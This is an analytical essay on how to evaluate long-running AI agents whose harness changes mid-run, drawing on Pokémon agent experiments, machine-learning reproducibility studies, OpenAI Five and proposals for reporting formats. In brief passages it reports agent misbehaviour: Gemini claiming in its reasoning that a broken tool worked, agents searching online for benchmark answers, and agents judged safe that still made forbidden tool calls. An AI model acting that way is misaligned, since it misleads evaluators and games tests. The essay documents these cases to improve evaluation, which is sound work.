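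Accepting a changed run makes sense here partly because wrongly rejecting the result could do more harm than wrongly accepting it. If evaluators accept the result and the help mattered more than they thought, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If they reject it because the harness changed, the developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards it needs.

Ranking two models requires evidence of a difference between them, so showing that both can reach the goal isn't enough. If model A got the scanner on day four and model B never did, B may have failed only because it lacked the scanner. But if A succeeds with little help and B fails with all of the same help and more, A is probably better, provided the extra help didn't hurt B. Extra help sometimes does hurt, as the Flash-Lite results below show.

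### Scoring the model or the whole agent

Researchers disagree about whether to compare models at all. Lewis argues that evaluations of coding agents should test the model and harness as one unit. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also recommends comparing pairs of harness and model.

One good reason for this view is that nobody observes a model acting without a harness. Even a simple harness determines what the model sees and when it stops, so the score isn't a neutral measurement of the model. People also use whole agents, so a model with an excellent score in a harness they can't get is of little use to them. Liu and Han go further and conclude that one can't say which harness is better without specifying the model.

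Some decisions are about the model itself. A developer that is about to publish a model's weights needs to know what people could do with them in any harness. A company with an established product may want to replace the model and keep everything else. And if researchers only report results for whole agents, readers may mistake better harnesses for better models. *HarnessX* (2026), a system for building and improving harnesses, stores the model's settings separately from the harness's. Researchers can therefore replace either one and test different combinations, even though neither can do the task alone.

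I think both sides are right. Every score belongs to a pair, and a claim about the model is an inference from several pairs. The inference depends on which pairs we compare. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the models in the earlier two-by-two experiment on 63 command-line tasks, show how much this matters:

| Comparison | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | Which model suits someone who uses OpenHands? |
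| Both in Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | Which model suits someone who uses Pi? |
| Average of the two harnesses | 43.7% | 54.8% | Which model is the safer choice if either harness is equally likely? |
| Each in its better harness | 57.1% | 60.3% | Which model does better in a harness that suits it? |

Claude leads in OpenHands and GPT leads in the other three rows, although its lead in the last of them is only two tasks. Comparing each model in its best harness also favors the model whose developers tried more harnesses, since the best of ten noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of two.

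Evaluators can't fill in any of these rows for a changed run, because it has no single harness to put in the first column. They could instead compare two maintained agents by applying the same written rule for changes to both, ideally without knowing which model they are helping.

### Agents that refine their own harness

The dispute is harder to settle when the model writes parts of the harness itself. Freezing the harness removes some of the behavior the evaluators want to test, but letting models edit it means that two models will soon be working in different harnesses.

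Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, studied such agents in Pokémon games. (This is the same Joel Zhang who ran the *Pokémon Blue* streams.) In their system, one instance of a model plays the game and another instance of the same model, called the Refiner, improves the harness:

1. The agent plays for a set number of steps with the current harness.
2. The Refiner reads the record of those steps and looks for problems, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or a goal with no progress.
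3. It rewrites the system prompt. It also adds, edits or deletes sub-agents, which are helpers for particular jobs; skills, which are reusable routines, including programs; and memories.
4. The agent continues from the same point in the game with the new harness.

The game never restarts, so one run can contain many configurations. The agent can also make such edits itself while it plays. Karten and colleagues compared these conditions:

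| Condition | What the agent starts with | Does the harness change? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Screenshots, a text map of nearby tiles, the game's buttons and a general prompt | No |
| Expert | Tools that people built, including a route planner and a damage calculator, plus a list of objectives | No |
| Self-refined from scratch | The minimal harness | Yes |
| Self-refined, frozen | The skills, sub-agents and memories from an earlier successful run | No |
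| Self-refined, updating | The same inherited material | Yes |

In *Pokémon Emerald*, they ran three Gemini models of different sizes for 24 hours at a time and counted how many of 31 milestones each reached. The last milestone is the third of the game's eight gyms, so 100% doesn't mean finishing the game. These are the medians:

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-refined harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | From scratch, 100% for $130; with an inherited harness, 96–100% for $110–140 |
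| Flash | 77% for $30 | Updating, 80% for $42; the other two variants gave less consistent results |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at a similar or higher cost |

Pro could already reach nearly all the milestones with the minimal harness, and a difference of 2 percentage points is less than one milestone. Refinement mainly cut Pro's cost, by about 40%. Flash cost $12 more and reached about one more milestone, a difference that could easily be chance. Flash-Lite did worse in every self-refined variant.

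Self-refinement closed most of the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert harnesses on the early milestones. Most of the remaining gap was in multi-turn battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

Pro's run from scratch is good evidence that the model can get this far when it *starts* with a minimal harness and nobody helps. Getting this far while staying *within* a minimal harness is a different result, which Pro also nearly achieved, at a higher price.

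The frozen variant tests whether the finished harness is useful from the beginning, and for Pro it seems to be. But that harness came from a successful run, and its memories contained facts about the same game. A new run with those memories should do better even if the tools are no good. Testing the skills and sub-agents without the memories would help.

It's less clear whether refinement should continue after a harness works. *Continual Harness* reports in its main text that the updating variant was more efficient in *Pokémon Red* than starting from scratch at every milestone. But an appendix describes the updating variant falling behind both the from-scratch runs and the minimal harness. In that account, the agents had stopped using most of their inherited sub-agents, and only about 6% of their sub-agent calls went to inherited ones. The new sub-agents had not gone through the same repairs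 and worked less well. The two accounts can't both be right if they refer to the same runs and the same measure. If the appendix is correct, these runs are a clear case of later edits damaging a harness that had worked.

### Yellow Legacy and Crystal

Zhang's later streams are an uncontrolled version of this experiment. In *Pokémon Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made version of *Pokémon Yellow*, he removed the hand-built helpers and let Gemini create sub-agents, run code and keep a notepad. Gemini finished the game on hard mode in August 2025 and *Pokémon Crystal* in November. It built its own route planners and battle advisers without anyone asking. Gemini didn't do all the refining, though, because people watching the streams still revised the system prompt and the built-in tools.

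Before the final battles of *Yellow Legacy*, the agent has to win four others in a row. Gemini rewrote its battle strategist repeatedly during this stage and beat the champion on its fourth try. The rewrites may well have helped, but an agent with a constant 25% chance of winning each try would also have won within four tries about 68% of the time. Zhang could have tested whether the rewrites helped by replaying the battle from a saved state with the old and new strategists.

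An agent may also build a tool and then misuse it or never use it. Gemini tried to fly to a power plant, which the game doesn't allow. It wrote a tool to operate the flight menu, then called it in the wrong format. The harness ignored the calls, but Gemini described the tool as working in its reasoning and spent 1,003 turns in this loop. Someone who judged the run by Gemini's account would have wrongly counted the tool as a success. In the later controlled runs on *Red* and *Emerald*, agents never used most of the skills they had written.

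Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Crystal*, using what Karten and colleagues call the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns, with about 60% fewer tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a lighthouse and needed 16,403 turns to earn the badge that follows it. But both models could edit their harness, so they shared only the starting harness and the rules. The race is reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is better at building and playing combined, but it doesn't separate the effect of writing better tools from that of playing better with the tools available.

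### Separating the builder from the user

Evaluators can separate these two abilities by saving the final harness and giving it to agents that start from the beginning. Let $S(u, b)$ be the score of model $u$ in the frozen harness that model $b$ built, and $S(u, 0)$ its score in the original harness. For two models, A and B, the useful comparisons are:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
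| $S(A, A) - S(A, 0)$ | How much A's harness helps A when it starts again |
| $S(B, A) - S(B, 0)$ | How much A's harness helps B |
| $S(A, A) - S(A, B)$ | Which of the two built the better harness for A |
| $S(A, A) - S(B, A)$ | Which of the two does better in A's harness |

Everything else should stay the same, as in the comparisons in *TransHarness* (2026), which presents a method for improving harnesses across tasks.

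These tests could explain Flash-Lite's poor results. If Flash-Lite did well in a harness that Pro had built, it would mainly need help with building one. If it still did badly, it probably couldn't use the tools. Karten and colleagues don't specify which model built the harness that Flash-Lite inherited, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models differ more in how well they use harnesses than in how well they update them. Seven models each updated harnesses, and the average gains from the best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 points on each of three benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, updated harnesses about as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

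When the researchers instead varied the model that did the tasks, the gains on software repair ranged from 2.4 to 19.3 points. Qwen3-235B, a mid-level model on that benchmark, gained the most, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points. On another benchmark, Qwen3-32B loaded a relevant skill in 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus, and often stopped following the instructions partway through. Each reported gain is the best of three updaters, so luck makes them all look somewhat larger. Each pair of updater and task model also developed its own harness as it worked, so the experiment doesn't quite test handing a finished harness to a model.

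*HarnessX* seems to show the opposite pattern. Its weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 44.0 points on a set of simulated household tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. But in *HarnessX* a separate meta-agent edited the harness, whereas Flash-Lite had to refine its own. Flash-Lite also played Pokémon for 24 hours, which gives a weak model more time to lose track of its instructions.

*Evo-Bench* isolates the builder more directly. In its main experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the tasks while nine models took turns improving its harness. Huang and colleagues then froze each final harness and tested it on 448 new tasks. The original harness scored 29.7, the new ones scored from 35.9 to 46.3, and harnesses designed by people scored 47.5. The researchers had chosen tasks that respond to the quality of the harness, so gains on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller. They also describe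 the harnesses as transferable between models, but they tested this by repeating the whole rewriting process with each new model. The experiment therefore shows that the process works with several models, but it doesn't show whether a finished harness would work with a different model.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* does include that test. An agent based on GPT-5.4 spent ten rounds improving a harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Lin, Liu and colleagues then froze the result and gave it to other models without further changes:

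| Model and tasks | Original harness | Frozen new harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.4 |

The new harness clearly helps models other than GPT-5.4. But those models attempted the same 89 tasks that the agent had used to improve the harness, so some of the gain may come from lessons about those tasks. On the 500 different tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the gain was equivalent to solving two more tasks, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

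Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tried a version of the same method on a newer Terminal-Bench release. They used 45 tasks to improve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The average final test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the harness changes. With so few test tasks, they could easily have missed a gain of a few points, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the larger gains would extend to new tasks.

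A frozen harness can even lower an agent's score on a new task. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a harness that an existing method had tuned on one secure-coding benchmark scored 36.7 on a second benchmark, compared with 46.7 for the original harness. The paper's own method stores general improvements separately from fixes for one benchmark and carries over only the general ones. It scored 70.0 in the same test. If the log separated these two kinds of edit, evaluators of long runs could do something similar, for example by keeping an agent's route planner and leaving out its map of one cave.

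An agent that keeps rewriting its harness also gets more attempts, and those attempts alone may explain the gain. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the original harness the same budget for repeated tries. It scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench when test results were used to choose among five tries, compared with 69.7% for one try in the improved harness.

The result was very different in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the agent has to work out the rules. With 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only revise its approach and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools. This is good evidence that Opus 4.8 can make use of the freedom to change its harness during a long task, which a test that froze the harness from the first action would not have shown. It isn't evidence that any of the final harnesses would work from the start, because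 each game had its own harness and the researchers counted the best score reached along the way.

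## Lessons from earlier reproducibility failures in machine learning

Machine learning researchers ran into many of these problems before agents could work for days. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups repeated well-known experiments and found that luck, extra tuning or small details of the code explained much of the apparent progress. Their proposed remedies had mixed results.

### Luck and code details in reinforcement learning

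In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network. The result depends partly on a random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. If the groups had been labeled as two algorithms, the difference could have been published as a real finding. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used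 five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

Details of the code mattered too. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of an algorithm called TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings:

| Version of TRPO | Average reward after training (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| The original code | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 |

A new method that scored 1,900 would have looked like a breakthrough compared with the Baselines version but no improvement over the original.

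Henderson and colleagues recommended more seeds, significance tests and full disclosure of settings and code. Four years later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that 3 to 10 runs were still usual, mostly because of the compute required. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 games that needed less compute, and concluded that a reliable comparison of median scores needed 50 to 100 runs.

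Agarwal and colleagues also found a ranking that depended on the scoring procedure. The algorithm CURL had a higher published score than another, DER, but CURL's score came from a procedure that involved taking a maximum over several evaluations, rather than the usual score at the end of training. When they scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead of CURL's published result.

Since few groups could do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting a range of plausible scores. They also recommended averaging only the middle half of the scores, which gives steadier results from a handful of runs. These methods are more realistic, but they still need several runs, and with only three the ranges are too narrow.

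The lesson about seeds applies directly to a ten-day agent run. One run before a harness change and one after it are a sample of two, and no statistical method can fix that. The lesson about CURL applies when evaluators score a changed run by its best segment or best checkpoint. Before the run, they need to choose the point at which they will score it, and they need to use the same point for every model.

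### Methods that won because someone tuned them harder

Before training a network, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate. Trying many settings and keeping the best is called tuning, and researchers tend to tune their own method more than the one they want to beat.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested how much this mattered for three language model designs. They gave each design the same automatic tuning, which took about 1,500 trials for one of them. The scores below are perplexities on a standard set of news text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

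| Design | Earlier published score, at a similar size | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from 1997 | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network, from 2016 | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS, a design found by automated search in 2016 | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was larger than chance would explain, so the change in ranking is probably real. They couldn't rule out that their setup happened to favor LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the newer designs had already received more tuning.

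Equal tuning worked well in this experiment, but not all researchers adopted it. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found similar problems in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Many papers reported that a new method had more than doubled the accuracy of one from 2006. Under equal conditions, the 2006 method scored 68.1% on a set of bird photographs, and a method from 2019 scored 67.3%. The best newer methods scored higher on two other image sets, but by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

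Some of the earlier gains came from pairing the new method with a stronger network. Others came from comparing it with a badly implemented version of the old method, whose low scores researchers copied from paper to paper. In one case, the public code froze part of the network during training, which added 2 points according to a comment in the code, but the paper didn't mention the freezing.

The most relevant mistake for agent runs is what Musgrave and colleagues call training with test set feedback. Most of the papers they reviewed had no separate data for tuning. Researchers checked accuracy on the test images at regular intervals during training and reported the best figure. They also used the test images to choose their settings.

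An operator who edits a harness while watching the agent's progress is also tuning on the test. They use the result to decide which edits to keep, so it can't also be an independent check on those edits. Musgrave and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning on half of the image categories and testing on the other half. The equivalent for an agent is a confirmatory run on a task that nobody used during development.

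### Counting the attempts

Even when two models are tuned equally, the amount of tuning can change which one performs better. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the better expected result with fewer than 10 tuning trials each, but the neural network did with more. Readers therefore need to know the number of trials, as well as the winner, to choose between the two.

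Dodge and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the expected best score from one trial, two trials and so on. Their formula gives too low an estimate because it allows the same trial to count twice. If three trials scored 40, 50 and 60, the formula gives 54.4 as the expected best of two. Averaging the best score over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 56.7.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the first method gives an estimate that is too low on average, and that the second method corrects it. The paper also tested a common way of calculating 95% confidence intervals for this quantity. With 50 trials in total, the intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

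The size of the problem is easy to estimate when evaluators score several versions of a harness separately. Suppose all the versions are equally good, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best one will overstate the true level by this much on average:

| Versions tried | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
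| 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 |

We can't make the same calculation for edits within one long run, because each edit builds on the last and none gets its own score. Dodge and colleagues' formula doesn't apply to these edits either, because it assumes that a computer picks the settings at random. They consider manual tuning the least reproducible kind because different people make different decisions.

The report should still state how many edits the operator made, including any later reversed, and which results the operator looked at before making them.

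### Information that leaks from the answers

Leakage happens when a model is developed using information it wouldn't have in real use, such as examples from the test set. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined studies that predict civil wars, in which complex models had seemed much better than logistic regression. When they corrected the errors, most of that advantage disappeared. They proposed an information sheet on which researchers justify the absence of each kind of leakage. Completing the sheet forces researchers to think about leakage, but a researcher who doesn't know about a leak can still fill it in wrongly.

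Data leaks have already affected agent evaluations. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. After they had paid for the runs, automated log analysis showed that one harness for a customer-service benchmark leaked data. This made its results invalid, so they excluded it from their analysis. The logs also showed agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving the task.

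An edit made during a run can leak test information to the agent. If the operator has read the test cases and adds "remember to check for empty tables" to the prompt, the agent has received part of the answer. Someone should therefore check every edit for information that comes from the test, even if the setup passed the same check at the start of the run.

### One model with two MMLU scores

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports two different scores for the same weights of LLaMA-65B, a language model from Meta, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The model scored 63.7% with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8% with lm-evaluation-harness, a popular alternative. The two programs presented the questions and extracted the answers differently.

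The way a program extracts a letter from A to D can matter a lot. One program may compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the four letters, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers. A model may assign the highest probability to B among the letters, but to the text of answer C among the full answers.

Comparing models with the same code removes this difference between them, but the choices made in that code may still be wrong. A reporting rule is the procedure that turns recorded runs into a score. Masters and colleagues found that applying a different rule to the same outputs could change scores by up to 20.9 points. They recommend publishing the model's outputs together with the rule, so that other people can apply a different one.

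This remedy works for changes to how a program reads the answers, but not for changes to how it presents the questions, because nobody knows what the model would have replied to the other version. For the same reason, evaluators can regrade an agent's saved work with a new hidden scorer but need a new run if they change the agent's prompt.

### What checklists achieved

Good reporting was rare before conferences asked for it. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing:

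| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Best settings found | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Method of searching for settings | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Range of settings searched | 8% |

None of the papers included everything on Dodge and colleagues' list. Researchers reported the best-performing settings much more often than the number of settings they had tried.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2018 and required one with every submission in 2019. It also encouraged researchers to submit code and organized a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that about three quarters of accepted papers in 2019 came with code, up from about half the year before.

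That is a real improvement in disclosure, but it's weaker evidence that the results became more reproducible, because a paper can come with code and still rest on three lucky runs. The conference also introduced its measures together, without a comparison group, so we can't tell how much the checklist contributed. A checklist can get researchers to disclose how few runs they did, but it doesn't give them the budget for more. Two years after it became compulsory, Agarwal and colleagues still found that small numbers of runs were the norm.

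The missing failure counts in Masters and colleagues' audit of agent software suggest that habits also don't carry over automatically to a new kind of research. For a long run, a checklist can establish whether a log of harness changes exists, but someone still has to compare the log with the configuration.

### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The closest precedent for a run that changes while it is in progress is OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game *Dota 2* by playing against itself. It started training on June 30, 2018, and beat the world champions, OG, two games to none on April 13, 2019.

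*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system changed during those months. The team enlarged the neural network, gave it new information about the game and let it use more items and actions. The game's maker, Valve, also released new versions with different rules. The last of these changes came eight days before the match against OG.

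Restarting training after every change would have taken too long, so the team developed a method called surgery. They transferred what the old network had learned to a new one that fit the changed game or design. For example, when they added units to a layer, they set the new units' outgoing connections to zero. The enlarged network then behaved exactly like the old one at first and could learn to use the new units later.

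Berner and colleagues count more than twenty surgeries, but their dated table has only 15 entries after the start of training because it leaves out minor changes and surgeries they reversed after training failed. This record is far better than the one for Zhang's first Pokémon run, but it still omits attempts that a reader would want to count.

After the match, the team trained a second system, Rerun, from the beginning with the final game version and network design.

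| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 months, including 180 days of training | 2 months |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Computing used to update the network, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the match against OG | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

(A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day.)

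Rerun showed that the final setup could produce an agent at least as good as OpenAI Five without the months of alterations, using about a fifth of the computing. It also showed that this setup could exceed OpenAI Five's skill. The team stopped Rerun while it was still improving, once they had confirmed what they wanted to know.

The team found Rerun's final setup through the first ten months of work on OpenAI Five, so that work wasn't wasted. Including it, Rerun took at least 920 petaflop/s-days of compute. Twenty fresh runs of Rerun's size, one after each major change, would have used about 3,000. Continuing training through the changes and restarting once at the end was a sensible compromise. These figures exclude the compute used to play the training games and run many smaller experiments.

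Rerun also couldn't show why OpenAI Five ended up weaker. The surgeries may have limited what the network could learn later, earlier training under different rules may have left bad habits, or the settings may have been poor. Before a tournament in August 2018, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement, and the system lost both its games. Berner and colleagues concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose such settings, and an operator on day nine of a struggling agent run is under similar pressure.

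One leftover from an abandoned experiment measurably hurt performance. The team had briefly varied how selfishly the five players behaved, then dropped the idea, but 128 values from it stayed in the network because surgery couldn't easily remove them. Someone later set them all to zero, and the new version won about 55% of its games against the old one. An obsolete instruction left in an agent's notes is the same kind of carryover.

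The order of the changes could matter too. When the team trained with every item available from the start, the agents sometimes got worse because of an item called Divine Rapier, which an enemy can pick up when its owner dies. When the team repeated the experiment without the item, the agents kept improving. OpenAI Five encountered the item only after it had learned to play for the team's shared reward, which may be why it avoided the problem. So a failed confirmatory run doesn't prove that the first run's success was a fluke, because the final harness may contain a tool that helps an agent on day six but confuses it on day one.

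Rerun was also trained only once. Its 98% win rate against OpenAI Five leaves little doubt that it was the better agent, but one run can't show how often training with the final settings would go this well.

### Hosted models and expensive runs

OpenAI Five played OG after the alterations, in new games that began from the normal starting position, so its victory was good evidence about the final agent even without Rerun. When the harness changes during an agent run, the score comes from the altered run itself and includes any progress the agent made with help, so the agent hasn't had an equivalent test.

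OpenAI also had its own network and training code, so it could start Rerun a month after the match. Evaluators who use a hosted model may not be able to wait that long. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights behind the same address without notice. Services that pass requests to several providers may also run less precise copies of a model under the same name. The interface can change even when the model doesn't. For example, OpenAI removed one option for two of its models, which broke several harnesses. A team that plans a confirmatory run should therefore start it soon after development ends.

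Most long runs are also too expensive to repeat many times, so most teams will have to settle for a few repeats. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 agent runs, or less than $2 each. At the $12,000 assumed earlier for a ten-day run, the 100 repeats that Agarwal and colleagues used would cost $1.2 million.

Melis and colleagues could retrain a 1997 design twenty years later because they had its description and the data. If a vendor has retired the model behind a ten-day run, the saved prompts, outputs and tool results may be all that later researchers can study, which makes the records of each run more valuable.

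## What to disclose with the result

Later researchers can use the records of a long run only if the evaluators publish them, or at least describe what they contain. Many published results don't include enough detail even to identify the harness. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. The reports had used different harnesses, and the version label of one harness had since been reassigned to different code. Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

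### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older sets of questions or short programming tasks. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five fields:

| Field | What it covers | Agent papers, average | Older benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
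| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, container hash | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, sampling, tries per task, date of the run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All applicable fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper got full marks for its harness, and none identified its container by a content hash. None gave the cost of running the agents, although one reported the number of model calls.

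The agent papers average lower than the older papers because of the fields for benchmark identity, cost and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the extra harness field pulls the agent papers' average down, but by their own scores, removing it would lower the average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. The older papers' lead on cost is partly an artifact of the scoring, since the only paper with full marks for cost got them for reporting the computing used in training.

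The audit was a small pilot, and its scoring wasn't entirely consistent. The SWE-bench paper lost half a mark for not naming the software that ran its open model, but the AgentBench paper got full marks despite leaving out the same detail. The auditor had to score two of the agent papers from their abstracts and code repositories. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it's weak evidence about how people report results today.

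Every zero in the audit came from an omission, not a false statement. If researchers leave details out mainly because nobody asked for them, software that records them automatically should help more than stricter reviewers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent tools save a summary at the end of each run.

### Failed runs and scoring rules

Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents. None reported the number of runs skipped or lost to errors next to the headline score. Of these repositories, 31 dropped failed runs without any visible count, 11 absorbed them into the score, and 9 logged them elsewhere. The total is 51 because one repository handles failures in two ways and is counted twice.

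Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs, four crash, and three of the other six succeed. The success rate is 50% if crashed runs are excluded and 30% if they count as failures. Either rule can be reasonable, but a reader who sees only "50%" can't work out the other figure.

Masters and colleagues found a real example on SWE-bench Verified. Two harnesses used the same version of GPT-4o, but one submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for 4. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points if missing patches counted as failures and 13.3 points if they didn't.

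Among the benchmarks rescored this way, a set of machine learning competitions had the largest difference, 20.9 points. The same submissions passed 34.2% of the time if a pass meant beating the median competitor, and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. The two rules measure different things, so the gap is less alarming if the report states which rule it used. A result on τ-bench, a test of tool use, is more worrying because changing how the grader judged the same tool calls moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the choice of rule moved scores by only 0.6 points. Agent runs leave more room for judgment about what counts as an attempt or a success.

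Publishing the full records also lets others ask new questions. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed 4,855 agent responses that a safety benchmark had labeled safe because the text refused or avoided harmful content. In 1,002 of them, the agent had made a forbidden tool call anyway.

### Four formats compared

Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting these details, two of them with almost the same name. The Harness Card in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes a harness in seven layers. The HarnessCard in *Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has nine required fields and two recommended ones. Masters and colleagues' rollout cards preserve the record of a run and the rule that produced its score. Gertler and colleagues' specification has 15 required fields, three of which describe an individual run.

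| | Harness Card (seven layers) | HarnessCard (eleven fields) | Rollout card | Gertler and colleagues' specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outside the seven layers | Version and settings | Version with each event | Version for each role |
| Harness settings | Yes | Yes | No required list | Eight components |
| Actions and outputs | What the harness logged | Which traces exist | The record itself | Not required |
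| Scoring rule | Checks and evaluation entry point | Success criteria and number of runs | The rule, and what it ignores | Not required |
| Parts that may change | No | No | No | Yes, with how the harness enforces the limits |
| Change during a run | No field | Human interventions only | Old and new value, who, why, when | Old and new value, requester, authorization, time in force, reversal |

Only the last two formats can properly record a change made during a run. If an operator adds a web browser on day four, a Harness Card can list the browser among the tools or leave it out, but it has no place for the date. In a HarnessCard, the evaluators could mention the browser under human interventions, but that field wouldn't fit if a vendor's automatic update had added it.

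A rollout card has a separate append-only file for changes. The entry for the browser could give the old and new tool lists, the operator's name, the reason and the time. But the format doesn't specify which harness changes belong in the file, so two teams could both publish valid cards even if only one recorded the browser change. Gertler and colleagues' specification requires the entry, including who authorized the change, but doesn't require the agent's actions or the scoring rule.

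Combining the two makes sense for a long run, as Gertler and colleagues also suggest. A team that already uses one of the simpler cards could fill in a new card for each segment. A run with three changes would then have four cards, and a reader could compare them to see what changed, though not who changed it or why.

None of the four formats has a field for the hours people spent helping the agent. The sample summary from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit covers tokens, tool calls, running time and dollars, but not people's time. It also has room for only one system prompt, so it can't describe a run whose prompt changed partway through.

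### What leaderboards ask for

Some leaderboards already label the harness. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, may test a model with two harnesses and reports the results separately. The standard harness has the same minimal design for every model and lets the model carry forward notes. The other uses the model provider's own features for managing context, such as compaction. ARC Prize also publishes each model's settings and replays of its games. According to The Decoder, the official leaderboard allowed no custom harnesses at launch because ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the human work put into a harness.

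ARC-AGI-3 scores would be very hard to interpret without labels identifying the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the developer's own harness, compared with a current score of 30.16%. The post presents the gap as the benefit of a harness, although ARC Prize's standard setup is also a harness.

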